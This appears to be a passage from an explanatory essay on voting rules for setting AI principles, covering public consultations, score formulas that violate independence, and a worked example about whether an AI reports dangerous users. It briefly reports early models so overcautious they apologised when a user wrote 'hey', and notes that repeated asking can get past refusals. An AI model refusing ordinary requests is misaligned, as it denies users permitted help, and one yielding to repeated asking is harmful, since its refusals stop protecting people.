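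Unlike a voter, a chatbot user who dislikes the result can ask again. This is harmless in matters of taste, but if an AI refused a dangerous request nine times out of ten, a user who asked ten times would have a 65% chance of getting help at least once.

### How developers have consulted the public

Some developers have asked the public to help write the principles that all users share. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 US adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, which moderators reduced to 275. Each participant cast an average of 34 votes, with the choice to agree, disagree or pass.

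Software then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted on all the statements. Each statement's score was the estimated share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the estimated share of the second. The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, the list of principles it used in training. The lowest score they accepted was 0.723.

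The scores always produce a ranking and no participant is a dictator, but the rule violates independence. Suppose 100 people vote on statements S and T, and each statement has 80 supporters:

| | Group 1 (50 people) | Group 2 (50 people) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| S at first | 80% | 80% | 0.64 |
| T at first | 100% | 60% | 0.60 |
| S after regrouping | 100% | 60% | 0.60 |
| T after regrouping | 80% | 80% | 0.64 |

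If people change their votes on other statements, the software may sort them into different groups. This can reverse the order of S and T even if nobody changes their vote on either. Ranking statements by their overall share of support would avoid this, but a large group could then outvote a small one every time. Multiplying the groups' shares of support protects the small group, because a statement that most of its members reject gets a low score.

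The high cutoff also helped keep the principles consistent. A statement passed only if at least 72.3% of each group agreed with it. This is more than two thirds, so no three of the chosen statements could contradict each other if everyone voted on all of them and each person's votes were consistent.

Requiring agreement between the groups left contested questions unresolved. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* lists two conflicting statements that failed this requirement. One would have the AI put the common good above individual rights, and the other would have it put individual liberty above collective welfare. The AI will still face questions on which these principles conflict, and the vote doesn't settle how it should answer them.

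Anthropic trained one small model on the public's principles and another on its own. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions, and the two did equally well in language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. But the principles didn't determine everything about how the models behaved. Early versions of both were so cautious that one apologised for its harmful responses when a user wrote "hey". The developers fixed this by giving less weight to training data about harmlessness, a decision the participants hadn't voted on.

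In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four responses to each of several prompts. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the participants' preferences agreed about 80% of the time with those of an AI model applying the Model Spec. Where the two disagreed, researchers and AI models proposed changes to the Model Spec, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of them and rejected or postponed others.

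No voting rule connected the rankings to the final text. The reviewers could reject a change that every participant wanted, so the participants were advisers rather than voters, and the process doesn't guarantee weak Pareto. OpenAI had a reason to let reviewers do this, since participants judged single responses and might not have considered wider effects, such as large-scale political persuasion.

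More recent exercises have also been consultations. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges outside reviewers' feedback on Anthropic's current principles. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes discussions with people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which may influence later versions of the principles. Anthropic (2026) also surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI, so the results aren't a vote on how an AI should behave.

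Researchers are also trying to draw principles from people's reasons. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) scores general principles by how central they are among all the candidates, as a rough measure of consensus. This too violates independence, and someone might make an idea look more central than it is by submitting many versions of it.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects that relying on a fair process only replaces the problem of finding the right values with that of defining a fair process. That is still progress if people who disagree about values can agree on a process, but they are more likely to agree before they know what it will produce.

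### A worked choice

Suppose a developer has to decide what its AI should do when a user seems about to hurt someone. The alternatives are:

- **A:** urge the user to stop, but tell nobody.
- **B:** pass the conversation to a human reviewer at the company.
- **C:** alert the emergency services directly.

The organisers of the 2023 exercise removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because their model, unlike an AI with access to email, had no way to do so.

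Suppose a panel of 11 has the same rankings as the 11 voters. The five who rank ABC care most about privacy. The four who rank BCA want a person to check first, but prefer a direct alert to no report. The two who rank CAB trust the emergency services, but would rather have no report than let company staff read private conversations.

Personalisation won't work, because dangerous users would choose A. A lottery would protect some potential victims and not others in identical cases. Ratings are risky because, with the numbers used earlier, two ABC members could change the winner by exaggerating. The ratings would also leave out potential victims, who may not be users.

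The alternatives lie on a line from least to most intervention, but the rankings of the two CAB members don't fit it. Discussion is worth trying before the vote. If the company promised to use independent reviewers bound by confidentiality, those two might change to CBA, and majorities would then rank B over C over A.

If the two don't change their minds, the developer needs a closed list and a rule that relaxes independence. The Borda count elects B, and Ranked Pairs elects A. Someone could easily invent near-copies here, for example by splitting B into review by employees and review by contractors. That favours Ranked Pairs, so the developer would adopt A, although six of the 11 prefer C to A.

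The result is fragile because a single changed ballot could create a tie. If one ABC member switched to CAB, the majorities for A over B and for C over A would both be 7 to 4, and Ranked Pairs would need a tie-break to choose between A and B. The developer should therefore use a much larger panel and announce the tie-break in advance. It should also announce the rule before anyone votes, because once it has seen the ballots, it could make B win by choosing the Borda count or A win by choosing Ranked Pairs.

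Other policies may suit other routes:

| Route | What the developer needs | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Personalise | Answers that affect only the user, and enough information about her | Other people bear the costs |
| Offer several answers | A question that doesn't require the AI to act | The list grows until it leaves nothing out |
| Rely on a pattern in preferences | A scale chosen before the vote | Many ballots don't fit, or majorities form a cycle |
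| Use ratings or welfare | Honest answers that are comparable between people | Ratings cluster at the extremes, or rescaling one group's ratings changes the result |
| Relax independence | Several people's separate rankings of the same responses | Adding a paraphrase or a weak response changes the winner |
| Close the list | A trusted author and a firm deadline | A new batch of candidates produces a different winner |
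| Use a lottery | Frequent decisions with low stakes | Users keep asking until they get the answer they want |
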